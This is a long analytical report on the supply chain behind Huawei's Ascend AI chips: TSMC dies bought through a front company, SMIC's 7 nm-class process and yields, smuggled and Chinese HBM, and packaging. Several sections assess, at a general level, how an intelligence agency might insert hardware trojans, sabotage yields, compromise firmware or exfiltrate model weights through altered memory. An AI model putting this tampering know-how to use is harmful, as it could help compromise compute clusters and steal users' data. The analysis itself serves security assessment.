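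A customer that buys openly from a foundry can visit the factory, ask for a batch's production records and return dies that fail. If it finds an unexplained change, it can demand an explanation and take the foundry to court. Huawei could do these things only through Sophgo, if at all, and asking too many questions might have exposed the scheme. It also had to rely on Sophgo's honesty for any records that Sophgo passed on. Huawei lost even this channel after October 2024, so it could not ask TSMC about a suspicious circuit if it found one in its stock now.

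Using Sophgo also meant that Huawei had to trust another company, one that received the design before TSMC did and was the intermediary between TSMC and Huawei afterwards. A spy at Sophgo could have altered the layout before it reached TSMC, without involving anyone in Taiwan, and could probably have learned the real customer's name much more easily than a spy at TSMC. Huawei could at least compare the finished dies with the file it gave Sophgo to check both companies.

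On balance, buying in secret probably reduced the risk of deliberate tampering with these dies. The lost records matter most when a buyer has no other way to check a part, and Huawei could still check the dies against its own design.

The secrecy may not work so well again. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, a foundry must presume that any chip made on a 14 or 16 nm process or better is a restricted AI chip, and must get an export licence unless an exception applies. This gives TSMC a reason to find out who is behind an order. The rule is meant to stop diversion, but if TSMC spotted a disguised Huawei order and told a government, that government would know the dies were for Huawei, which an attacker probably didn't know in 2023.

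The due diligence rule's legal position is uncertain because it relies on a licence requirement that first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce. The House committee says that, as far as it knows, foundries have followed the due diligence rule anyway, but it has asked BIS to confirm that the rule still applies. In June 2026 two senators warned of a related gap that could let front companies order custom chips from foundries such as TSMC, according to The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026).

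Huawei may already be using other front companies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that TSMC has also made the switches that link Ascend chips and a data centre server processor for Huawei through shell companies. TSMC says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. If they are right, these parts deserve more suspicion than the Ascend dies, because a switch or a host processor would be a better target for a spy than a logic die. If TSMC made any of them after October 2024, it did so when investigators already had reason to look for Huawei's orders there.

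## Ascend dies made by SMIC

Huawei has almost used up its stock of TSMC dies, so nearly all new Ascend chips will contain logic dies from SMIC. The US government has no authority over SMIC, so an American agency that wanted to alter these dies would have to do it through the machines and software that SMIC and Huawei use, an employee, or a computer network. American spies have broken into Huawei's network at least once.

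Huawei will depend on SMIC for years. SMIC makes the Ascend 950's logic dies on its N+3 process, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to use the same process for the Ascend 960. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027.

### How SMIC prints 7 nm-class chips

A foundry prints a circuit by shining light through a photomask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. TSMC's most advanced processes use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nm. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older machines that print with deep-ultraviolet light, at 193 nm. In a single exposure, these can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, but N+3 requires some lines only 32 nm apart.

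SMIC narrows the spacing between features by repeated patterning. It prints a row of temporary ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. It then removes the ridges, which leaves two thin walls for each one and halves the spacing. Repeating these steps with the walls as the new ridges halves the spacing again.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) worked out where SMIC does this by cutting through a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. The transistors' fins, the thin strips of silicon that carry the current, appear to start as ridges 128 nm apart and end up 32 nm apart after two rounds. The lowest layer of wiring also takes two rounds, and the next two layers take one each.

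Every extra round of patterning adds steps and cost. Each layer must also line up with the one below it to within a few nanometres, and repeated patterning makes alignment errors more likely. TSMC's comparable N6 process avoids some of these problems because its lowest wires are farther apart and need only one round.

SMIC's previous process, N+2, first appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. It is said to be a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. N+3 is a tighter version of N+2, and these are the main dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured or compared:

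| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard cell (the basic building block of a layout) | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing between transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Spacing between the lowest wires | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |

The smaller cells and gate spacing let N+3 fit about 22 percent more transistors into the same area than N+2. N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than N6. But N6 is several generations old. N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips, has 224 million, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

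TechInsights also examined the Kirin 9030 and concluded in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 falls well short of the 5 nm processes that other foundries sell. According to 3DTested, TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected "significant yield challenges" because SMIC has packed the wires so tightly without EUV.

### Yield and the smaller dies of the Ascend 950

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A simple formula estimates it from the die's area, A, and the average number of fatal defects per unit of area, D:

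Y = exp(−A × D)

The formula assumes that defects occur at random and that a single defect ruins a die. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so yield falls quickly as area grows.

If SMIC's process had 0.3 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, each logic die in the Ascend 910C, at about 665 mm², would have about 2 defects on average. The share of dies that work would then be exp(−2), or about 14 percent. The dies in the Ascend 950 measure about 400 mm², so their yield would be exp(−1.2), or about 30 percent.

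Smaller dies also waste less space at the wafer's round edge. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so SMIC would get about 11 working dies from a wafer of the larger ones and 43 from a wafer of the smaller ones. Both chips use two logic dies, so one wafer would supply 5 of the older chips or 21 of the newer ones, about four times as many, though each newer chip contains less silicon.

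The table below shows how much the result depends on the defect rate.

| Defects per cm² | 137 mm² phone chip | 400 mm² die (Ascend 950) | 665 mm² die (Ascend 910C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93% | 82% | 72% |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 66% | 30% | 14% |

The top row is close to the 73 percent yield roughly estimated for TSMC's Ascend dies in the previous section. At that defect rate Huawei would gain little by shrinking its dies. The middle row corresponds to an example from Epoch AI. Epoch assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chips work and calculates that only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate. Epoch thinks Huawei probably shrank its dies because of yield when it began relying more on SMIC.

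SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that its 7 nm yield was about 30 percent, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*. That yield would imply 0.3 defects per square centimetre if the estimate was for a 400 mm² die, or 0.18 if it was for a 665 mm² die. Huawei may be able to sell some imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts, in which case more dies would be usable than the formula predicts.

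### Capacity, expansion and Huawei's own plants

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China makes differ by more than a factor of two. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites a February 2026 Nikkei report that China produced fewer than 20,000 a month on 7 nm-class processes or better. SemiAnalysis had expected SMIC alone to approach 50,000 a month in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* favors the lower figure because the bank UBS estimates that all Chinese production at 28 nm and below totals only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month.

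Epoch expects Huawei to build 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take 2.14 million dies. At the 43 working dies per wafer in the yield example, SMIC would need to process about 4,100 wafers a month, before packaging losses. That is about a fifth of Nikkei's figure of 20,000, so SMIC could probably supply the dies even if that figure is right. This is consistent with Epoch's view that memory is what limits Ascend production.

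Fifteen chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors as well as its Ascend dies.

According to Nikkei, China wants to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and to add another 500,000 by 2030. The first target is ambitious and the second looks implausible. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said the company had bought some key machines but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so it might not be able to use them in 2026.

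The expansion would also involve more companies. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, on the government's instructions. Two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines, some for processes more advanced than 10 nm.

Huawei may also have its own plant. The Financial Times used satellite images and unnamed sources to identify three factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. It reported that Huawei ran one, while SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, and SwaySure, a memory company, ran the others, according to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. According to TrendForce, SiCarrier began as part of a Huawei laboratory. But sources told DIGITIMES that the plant attributed to Huawei probably belonged to another company, SWX.

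A cluster owner would struggle to establish provenance if even specialists disagree about who owns a factory. Establishing it is easier for now, because SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

### Whether low yield makes tampering easier

Analysts treat SMIC's low yield as a cost and supply problem. Any link to tampering is an inference, and two such links are plausible.

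Huawei gets only 43 good dies from a wafer, so it can spare fewer for inspection. To look closely for a hidden circuit, an inspector has to take a die apart layer by layer, which destroys it, and Huawei might be reluctant to lose any.

But Huawei can inspect rejected dies instead of sacrificing good ones. In the example, about 100 of the 143 dies on each wafer fail, and SMIC printed them with the same masks as the others. If somebody had added a circuit to the masks, it would be in the rejects as well. Inspectors couldn't use the rejects to find changes made later, during packaging, or to test how a suspicious circuit behaves when the chip is running.

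Alternatively, sabotage could be harder to notice among so many ordinary failures. Suppose an insider at SMIC slightly contaminated a machine, raising the defect rate from 0.30 to 0.35 per square centimetre. The yield of a 400 mm² die would fall from 30 to 25 percent, and Huawei would lose nearly a fifth of its output. Engineers might attribute this to the usual difficulties of a new process. On a mature line with a defect rate of 0.05, the same contamination would double the rate and be much easier to notice.

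This kind of sabotage would reduce the supply of chips without compromising any cluster, because most of the damaged dies would fail SMIC's tests. A change that let a die pass the tests and then produce occasional errors would be more dangerous. A difficult manufacturing process might help the attacker a little, because operators would expect some unreliability. Ahmad and Wagner found that two of the three types of processor core in the Kirin 9030 couldn't sustain their rated top speeds, which they think points to limits on heat, power or stability. If Ascend dies on N+3 have similarly thin margins, an operator might blame the process for errors caused by sabotage.

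Low yield hardly helps a spy, because the altered die has to work normally and the spy still needs a way to get data out.

### Foreign machines, software and people

According to 3DTested, SMIC developed N+3 with equipment it bought before 2022 and some Chinese machines. It still buys foreign equipment. Foreign suppliers will probably remain important as Huawei's methods change. For example, Huawei plans to stack logic dies in Ascend chips from 2030, and Epoch AI lists the European companies EV Group and Besi among the main makers of the machines that bond them. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

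The supplier of a chipmaking machine would find it hard to add a trojan through the machine itself. A lithography machine prints whatever is on the mask, and a bonding machine joins whatever dies it is given. The supplier could make either machine work badly, but an attacker who wants to add a working circuit has to change the masks or the files they are made from. The engineer who services the machine may therefore have more useful access. If the engineer can connect a laptop to the factory's network, an intelligence service might be able to reach those files through the laptop.

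Foreign design software is less of a threat to Huawei than to other Chinese designers. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei can't get software from the leading Western vendors because it is on a US trade blacklist, and that it has designed several phone processors with Chinese tools. The Western vendors therefore can't send Huawei malicious updates. Huawei may still have old copies of their software, but the vendors would have had to plant malicious code in them years ago.

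This is less convenient for Huawei and probably reduces its chips' performance. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of standard cells in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC offers N6 customers separate sets for density and speed. They think the limitations of Chinese design software are part of the reason. In this case, American export controls have made Huawei's chips both worse and harder for Americans to tamper with.

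Licensed circuit blocks are harder to assess. Huawei designs its own processor cores, but chip designers often license smaller blocks, such as the circuits that connect a chip to memory or to other chips. Huawei doesn't publish whose blocks it uses in Ascend dies. If it reuses blocks it licensed before the American restrictions, a trojan could have been in the design from the start, and comparing the finished die with the reference layout would not reveal it.

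SMIC also has American customers. The United States accounted for 7.8 percent of its revenue, or about $250 million, in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Most of this business probably uses older processes. Still, American companies exchange files with SMIC and have ordinary reasons to meet its staff, which gives an intelligence service some cover for approaching them.

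An agency's most direct option would be to recruit an employee. Someone who prepares mask files could alter a die without help from the rest of the factory. Chinese counterintelligence would make recruitment dangerous, and many employees would have no access to the relevant files, but the agency would need only one who did. If N+2 is a close copy of TSMC's N7, the agency could also find people outside China who understood the process well enough to help design the change.

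| Way in | What it could give an attacker | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Machine suppliers | Access to the factory during servicing | Machines print from masks that the supplier doesn't make |
| Design software | Changes to the circuit before fabrication | Huawei can't buy from the main Western vendors |
| Licensed blocks | A hidden circuit within an approved design | Huawei may use few foreign blocks in new chips |
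| Recruited employee | Changes to design or mask files | Recruitment in China, and limits on who can open the files |
| Network break-in | Theft or alteration of files from a distance | Network security and checks on the design |

### The NSA's operation against Huawei

The last row has a documented precedent. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, based on documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's Shenzhen headquarters in an operation it called Shotgiant.

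*N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, New York Times, 2014) dates the start of the programme to 2007 and reports that the NSA had found a way into Huawei's headquarters by 2010. Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) dates the operation to early 2009. The New York Times withheld technical details at the Obama administration's request, so its article doesn't explain how the NSA got in.

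According to Der Spiegel, the NSA copied a list of 1,400 Huawei customers, internal training documents for engineers and the source code of individual products. It could also read much of the company's email from January 2009 onwards, including messages from its founder, Ren Zhengfei. One internal NSA document described the agency as having "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military. It also wanted to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the company's customers abroad and, if the president ordered it, to carry out cyberattacks. A separately leaked NSA catalogue describes software implants for Huawei routers and firewalls, according to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. The implants sat in the boot ROM, which holds the first code a device runs at startup.

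In September 2023, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of the same break-in, saying that the agency had entered the servers in 2009 and monitored them continuously, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023). The accusation adds only a little to the evidence, because the ministry repeated much of what the leaked documents had already shown and had a political motive for doing so.

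None of these accounts describes a change to a chip's design or to anything in a factory. John Bumgarner, a security researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that even the hardware implants in the NSA's catalogue, which were for other companies' equipment, were very probably added after manufacture. The operation took place long before Huawei released the Ascend 910 in 2019, and Huawei has had more than a decade since then to improve its security.

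Shotgiant shows that American spies could get into Huawei's headquarters even though the company was Chinese-owned and Washington had no authority over it. This weakens the argument that China's clusters will be safe from American tampering once Chinese companies make all the parts.

Huawei's best defence against a dishonest foundry is to compare a finished die with its reference layout, but this would not reveal a change that an intruder in Huawei's network made to the layout before Huawei sent it to SMIC. SMIC would make the altered circuit, and the die would match the altered reference. Huawei might still notice, since engineers routinely check that a layout matches the circuit diagram it came from and keep earlier versions of both. To avoid detection, the intruder would have to alter several files consistently while many people were working on them. That is much harder than copying source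 code, which is all the NSA is known to have done with Huawei's product files.

A break-in could help attackers even if they altered nothing. Stolen design files would show where a hidden circuit might fit. Emails could reveal which customers would receive which chips, and this would solve much of the targeting problem.

Firmware may be the easier target. Huawei controls the firmware in Ascend chips, so an intruder who stole its signing key or slipped code into an official update might gain much of the power over Ascend clusters that Nvidia already has over its chips through its own firmware. The NSA's implants for Huawei routers and firewalls were firmware, and the agency could install the router implant over the internet. The agency would have fewer chances to intercept Ascend shipments, because a chip bound for a Chinese cluster can travel from SMIC to the packager and the customer without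 leaving China.

### One foundry and one main designer

Huawei designs the chips that provide most of China's domestic AI computing power, and SMIC is the only domestic source of advanced logic dies. An attacker who got into both companies could reach most new Chinese AI chips, and American intelligence agencies could easily identify both as targets.

A foundry normally gives chip designers the rules for its process and often a library of standard cells to build with, so all of SMIC's customers may share the same cells. If somebody altered a cell in the N+3 library, the change could spread to the chips of every designer that used that cell. A cell contains only a few transistors, which would limit what the change could do, but a cell that wore out early would be enough for sabotage.

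But a few factories are easier to guard than many. Beijing can vet their staff, restrict who enters and log who opens each file. If it discovered a spy, it would know which wafers to examine.

This argument is convincing for factories and people, but less so for networks. Huawei routed its employees' email through a central office in Shenzhen, and Der Spiegel reported that this was why the NSA could read so much of it after breaking in there. A central store of chip designs could create a similar weakness if Huawei protected it badly.

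China plans to build more factories, so one compromised site would affect a smaller share of the country's chips. But Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked companies would have to hire engineers quickly, install new machines and receive copies of SMIC's process files, and each step would give a foreign agency more openings.

If Huawei starts to make Ascend dies in its own plants, it will no longer have to trust another company's foundry, but it will also lose the separation between designer and manufacturer. At present, someone at SMIC who alters a die risks being caught if Huawei compares it with the original layout. An insider with access to both Huawei's designs and its factory could alter the die and the layout together, so that they still match. Huawei could keep the separation by assigning inspections to people who have no access to either.

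## Memory and packaging in Ascend chips

About a third of the Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026 probably contain South Korean memory. The US has banned sales of this memory to China, so Huawei relies on memory stacks that Chinese companies bought before the ban and others smuggled in since. An altered stack would be more useful for sabotage than for stealing data, and smugglers already damage some stacks by accident. Huawei hasn't said which companies package the chips, but they are probably Chinese.

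### The mix in 2026

Epoch AI matches each Ascend model to the memory it can use and estimates how much of that memory Huawei can get.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Not HBM, probably made by CXMT | 750,000 | 50% |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 29% |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 16% |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 5% |

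The two rows with foreign HBM add up to 510,000 chips, or 34 percent of the total. Half of all the chips have no HBM, and about two thirds of those that do have it use foreign stacks. Chips with foreign HBM provide a little over 40 percent of the computing power, because the 910C is faster than the 950, which Epoch rates at about half an H100. The 950s supply roughly 540,000 of the year's 880,000 H100-equivalents, and the 910Cs supply the other 340,000.

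### The Korean stockpile

The US government announced its controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Chinese buyers had expected the ban for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that these buyers acquired 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, which shipped 7 million in the last month alone. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers, so it sold the memory to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei.

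Bloomberg reported that the memory stacks TechInsights found in the 910C were of an older generation and that some came from SK Hynix. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since American restrictions took effect in 2020, according to SBS's *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*. If so, Huawei must have got the SK Hynix stacks through somebody else.

To estimate how many stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026, Epoch assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei built about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each, for a total of 6.1 million stacks. Epoch also assumes that a fifth of packages fail, so Huawei would have used about 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch adds 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the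 stockpile in 2025.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If Huawei had received 70 percent of the stacks, the rest would be enough for only 150,000 chips.

An attacker who altered Samsung's older HBM in 2024 could have expected much of it to go to China, since the buyers were openly Chinese and leading American chips had moved to newer generations. But the attacker would have had to start early. Epoch allows five months from the start of an HBM wafer to a finished AI chip, so most of the 7 million stacks Samsung shipped in December must have been finished or in production when Washington announced the ban. The rush left little time to prepare an altered version.

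Beijing seems to worry more about a shortage of Korean memory than about tampering. Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its HBM export controls during trade talks in 2025, and Patel and colleagues point out that they did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. The officials may have thought tampering unlikely, or may have considered the shortage a bigger problem.

### Stacks removed from other chips

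The American rules ban HBM stacks sold on their own but allow chips that contain HBM, as long as the processor is slow enough. In April 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis described how companies were allegedly exploiting this:

1. CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied stacks to Faraday, a company that designs chips for other firms.
2. Faraday had SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, mount the stacks beside a cheap 16 nm processor.
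3. Faraday shipped the package to China, where the buyer melted the solder and recovered the memory.

They suspected that SPIL used weak solder that melts at a low temperature, so that the stacks would come off easily.

The published evidence against these three companies is circumstantial. CoAsia's revenue rose steeply after the ban, but a distributor's revenue can rise for other reasons. By September 2025, CoAsia's and Faraday's revenues had returned to normal, and SemiAnalysis believed its reporting had stopped the trade.

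There is better evidence for the method. In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that smugglers had begun to use the same trick. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, one smuggler owns a chip design firm that makes the cheap processors. Tom's Hardware also asks whether this counts as smuggling if the rules permit it. The packages travel through Hong Kong to Shenzhen, where technicians heat them and pry off the memory. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) also reports that Chinese companies obtain HBM through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries.

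So SemiAnalysis was probably right about how the memory gets in, while its claims about CoAsia, Faraday and SPIL remain allegations.

Nobody knows how much memory arrives this way. South Korean customs officers had found about $560 million of trade violations by May 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). About a third of that involved strategic goods, a category that includes chips but isn't limited to HBM.

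Epoch's estimate has a weaker basis. Epoch treats any unusual revenue at CoAsia and Faraday as smuggling and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. This misses smugglers who use other companies, and the price may be out of date. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, now cost about $4,000, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. For a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $167 per gigabyte. At that price, the same revenue would buy less than a tenth as much memory as Epoch estimates. However, the broker was quoting a street price in China, and a distributor earlier in the chain would charge less. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario.

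Huawei may come to depend more on smuggled memory after the stockpile runs out. SBS reports that Huawei told some customers that its next leading chip, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and advised some of them to find the stacks themselves. At the broker's price, the six to eight stacks in one AI chip would cost $24,000 to $32,000, more than the roughly $20,000 that Epoch assumes a whole 950DT sells for.

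### What smuggling does to provenance

A stack that reaches Huawei this way may have passed through a distributor, a chip designer, a packager, a Hong Kong shipper, a Shenzhen workshop and a broker. Several of them have reason to hide what they did, and the technicians discard the processor it arrived with. Brokers also sell stacks taken from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stacks from cancelled projects. A buyer might therefore receive a used stack, or one from an unknown production lot, without paperwork that would reveal this.

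None of these handlers could easily add a hidden circuit, because they would have to separate dies that the memory maker had bonded together, change one and reassemble the stack. An intelligence service that wanted a trojan in the stack would still need the memory maker's help, although it could use a broker to deliver the altered batch.

The handlers could, however, damage the stack. Technicians who heat a package too quickly or for too long can warp or crack the memory, and a weakened stack might pass a short test and fail months later. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that HBM is already the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centres. An agency could pose as a broker and sell stacks it had deliberately overheated, and the buyer would probably blame a careless workshop. This would be much cheaper than a trojan, but it would only make clusters less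 reliable.

Huawei's advice to its customers also makes targeting easier. If a developer has to buy memory for its own order, the broker may know which company will use it. When Huawei draws on a common stock, an attacker can't easily tell which memory stack will end up in whose cluster.

### CXMT and XMC

A Chinese supply of HBM would remove the smugglers from the chain. The most likely supplier is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of conventional memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers to HBM at the end of 2025, and they expect that to rise to nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Conventional memory currently earns CXMT more and yields over three times as much memory per wafer, so the company has a commercial reason to expand HBM production slowly. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push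 it to go faster.

CXMT's progress has also been slower than forecast. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis thought the company was a year away from making reasonable quantities of HBM. CXMT has since sent Huawei samples of HBM3, an earlier generation than HBM3E. But Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling in June 2026 to produce eight-layer HBM3 stacks consistently, and they thought it might skip HBM3 altogether.

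The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, citing two unnamed sources, reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production within two months. It also reported that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and that in tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

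These yields are low partly because a stack can fail at many points. A simple formula for the overall yield is

Y = F × bⁿ

where F is the share of memory dies that work before stacking, b is the chance that one bond between dies succeeds, and n is the number of bonds. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 with 35 percent of dies working and 70 percent of stacks surviving assembly, which gives about 25 percent overall. An eight-layer stack has eight bonds, counting the one to the base die, so each bond would have to succeed about 95.6 percent of the time. With the same bonds, only 58 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 percent. That is the bottom of the range in Reuters' report.

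CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports an investment of at least $2.5 billion and a planned capacity of about 30,000 units a month, with completion due by the end of the year. The units are probably wafers, since the number matches Wang and colleagues' forecast for CXMT's HBM wafers at that date.

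The other Chinese producer, XMC, is a foundry in Wuhan. Since early 2024 it has been building an HBM line designed to make 3,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the line is producing. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that XMC was already making HBM wafers for Huawei, but only on a research scale. Epoch assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it.

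### Is Chinese HBM in volume production?

Tom's Hardware writes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, but Epoch expects CXMT and XMC to supply enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as volume. Epoch assumes that each of these 950DTs uses four memory stacks, so Huawei would need about a million stacks. That would be substantial production, but Samsung shipped seven times as many to China in a single month.

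Still, Epoch's figure looks high. It comes from a model based on wafer forecasts, not from observed deliveries. If CXMT only began limited production of HBM3E late in 2026, almost none of it could be in finished chips before 2027. The 950DTs would have to use CXMT's HBM3, which the company was still struggling to make in June.

The dispute matters a great deal for Huawei's supply but much less for the foreign share of its memory. If Chinese HBM supported only half as many chips as Epoch expects, 37 percent of the year's Ascends would contain foreign HBM. If it supported none, 40 percent would.

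The US government has no authority over CXMT or XMC, so tampering there would require the same kinds of infiltration as at SMIC. Recruiting an insider might be somewhat easier at CXMT because it has hired many people from abroad. A foreign agency could approach an engineer before the move to China, where recruitment would be much more dangerous. Wang and colleagues describe engineers who came from Micron, from Taiwanese companies and from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

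### Huawei's own memory and the 950PR

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 with memory under its own name, but it has no memory factory and doesn't say who makes the memory. XMC and CXMT are the obvious candidates. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to make the memory faster with a custom design that departs from the industry standard.

Huawei presumably knows whose dies it is using, but its customers may not. If Epoch's mix is right, one 950DT could contain memory from Hefei and another could contain smuggled memory from South Korea. So a customer could not avoid foreign memory by choosing the newer chip.

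Sources also disagree about the memory in the 950PR, which accounts for half of Huawei's output. Tom's Hardware writes that Huawei's Atlas 350, a card built around the chip, carries 112 GB of HBM. Epoch thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower kind used in phones. It notes that the 950PR's memory has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's, and that a picture said to show the chip has memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM.

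Supply estimates also support Epoch's interpretation. At 112 GB each, 750,000 chips would need 84 million gigabytes of memory, nearly four times what Epoch expects Huawei to get from China's HBM makers in 2026, but CXMT has plenty of LPDDR. Huawei may call its own product HBM even though it isn't built like standard HBM, so both descriptions could be defensible.

If Epoch is wrong and the 950PR uses HBM, most of that HBM would probably have to be foreign, and the share of Ascends with foreign memory could be as high as 84 percent. If the chip uses memory from CXMT, its exposure then depends on whether CXMT makes a special version for Huawei, because an American agent could alter a part that goes only to Huawei without affecting the phones and other products that use standard LPDDR.

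### What an altered stack could reach

HBM holds a model's weights and its working record of each conversation. The processor rereads that record for every word or part of a word it produces. An altered HBM stack would therefore have access to users' data as well as the model.

But the CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend 910Cs, contains 3,072 stacks, so each would hold only about a three-thousandth of the weights if developers spread one model evenly across the system. A thief would need altered stacks throughout the system and a way to reassemble the pieces.

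The base die would be the best place for the hidden circuit, because all of a stack's data passes through it. Samsung and SK Hynix have generally made their own base dies for the generations found in Ascend chips, so an attacker would not have had to involve another foundry. They use memory processes, which produce slower and bulkier logic than TSMC's. This would limit how complicated a hidden circuit could be, but one that counts to a preset number and then corrupts a few values could be very small. CXMT and Huawei don't appear to have said who makes the base dies for Chinese stacks. XMC is a plausible candidate, because it specialises in joining stacked dies.

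Getting data out is harder for a trojan in a memory stack than for one in a logic die, because all of the stack's data wires, more than a thousand in HBM3E, lead to the processor. Patel and colleagues explain that designers put HBM along two edges of the logic die and reserve the other two for connections to the outside. Since the logic die connects to both the memory and the outside, a trojan there could read data and place it in outgoing traffic.

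An attacker might still get data out of an altered stack without compromising a second part if the cluster's operator rents chips to the public. The attacker could rent time on the right chip and write a preset pattern into memory, which could trigger the altered stack to return data it had copied from an earlier customer. This would be a slow and unreliable way to steal a model, and it wouldn't work on a cluster that a developer keeps for itself.

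### How the parts go together

The packager uses tiny solder bumps to bond the two logic dies and the memory to an interposer, which can fit more wires into a small space than an ordinary circuit board can. It then fixes the interposer to a substrate and tests the result. Epoch assumes that a fifth of packages fail. When a package fails, Huawei loses the logic dies, and it also loses the expensive memory stacks unless it can salvage them.

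Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry, since foreign companies have outsourced this work to Chinese firms for decades. Reports about HBM identify several participants:

| Company | Reported role |
|---|---|
| Tongfu | Works with CXMT on packaging HBM |
| JCET | Is building capacity to stack HBM dies |
| SJ Semiconductor | Packages the HBM wafers that XMC makes for Huawei |
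| Huawei | Designs the chips and its own memory, and wants to do its own packaging |

The evidence for some of these roles is thin. Tom's Hardware notes that Tongfu's filings mention only conventional memory and flash. SJ Semiconductor's work for Huawei was still at research scale in August 2025.

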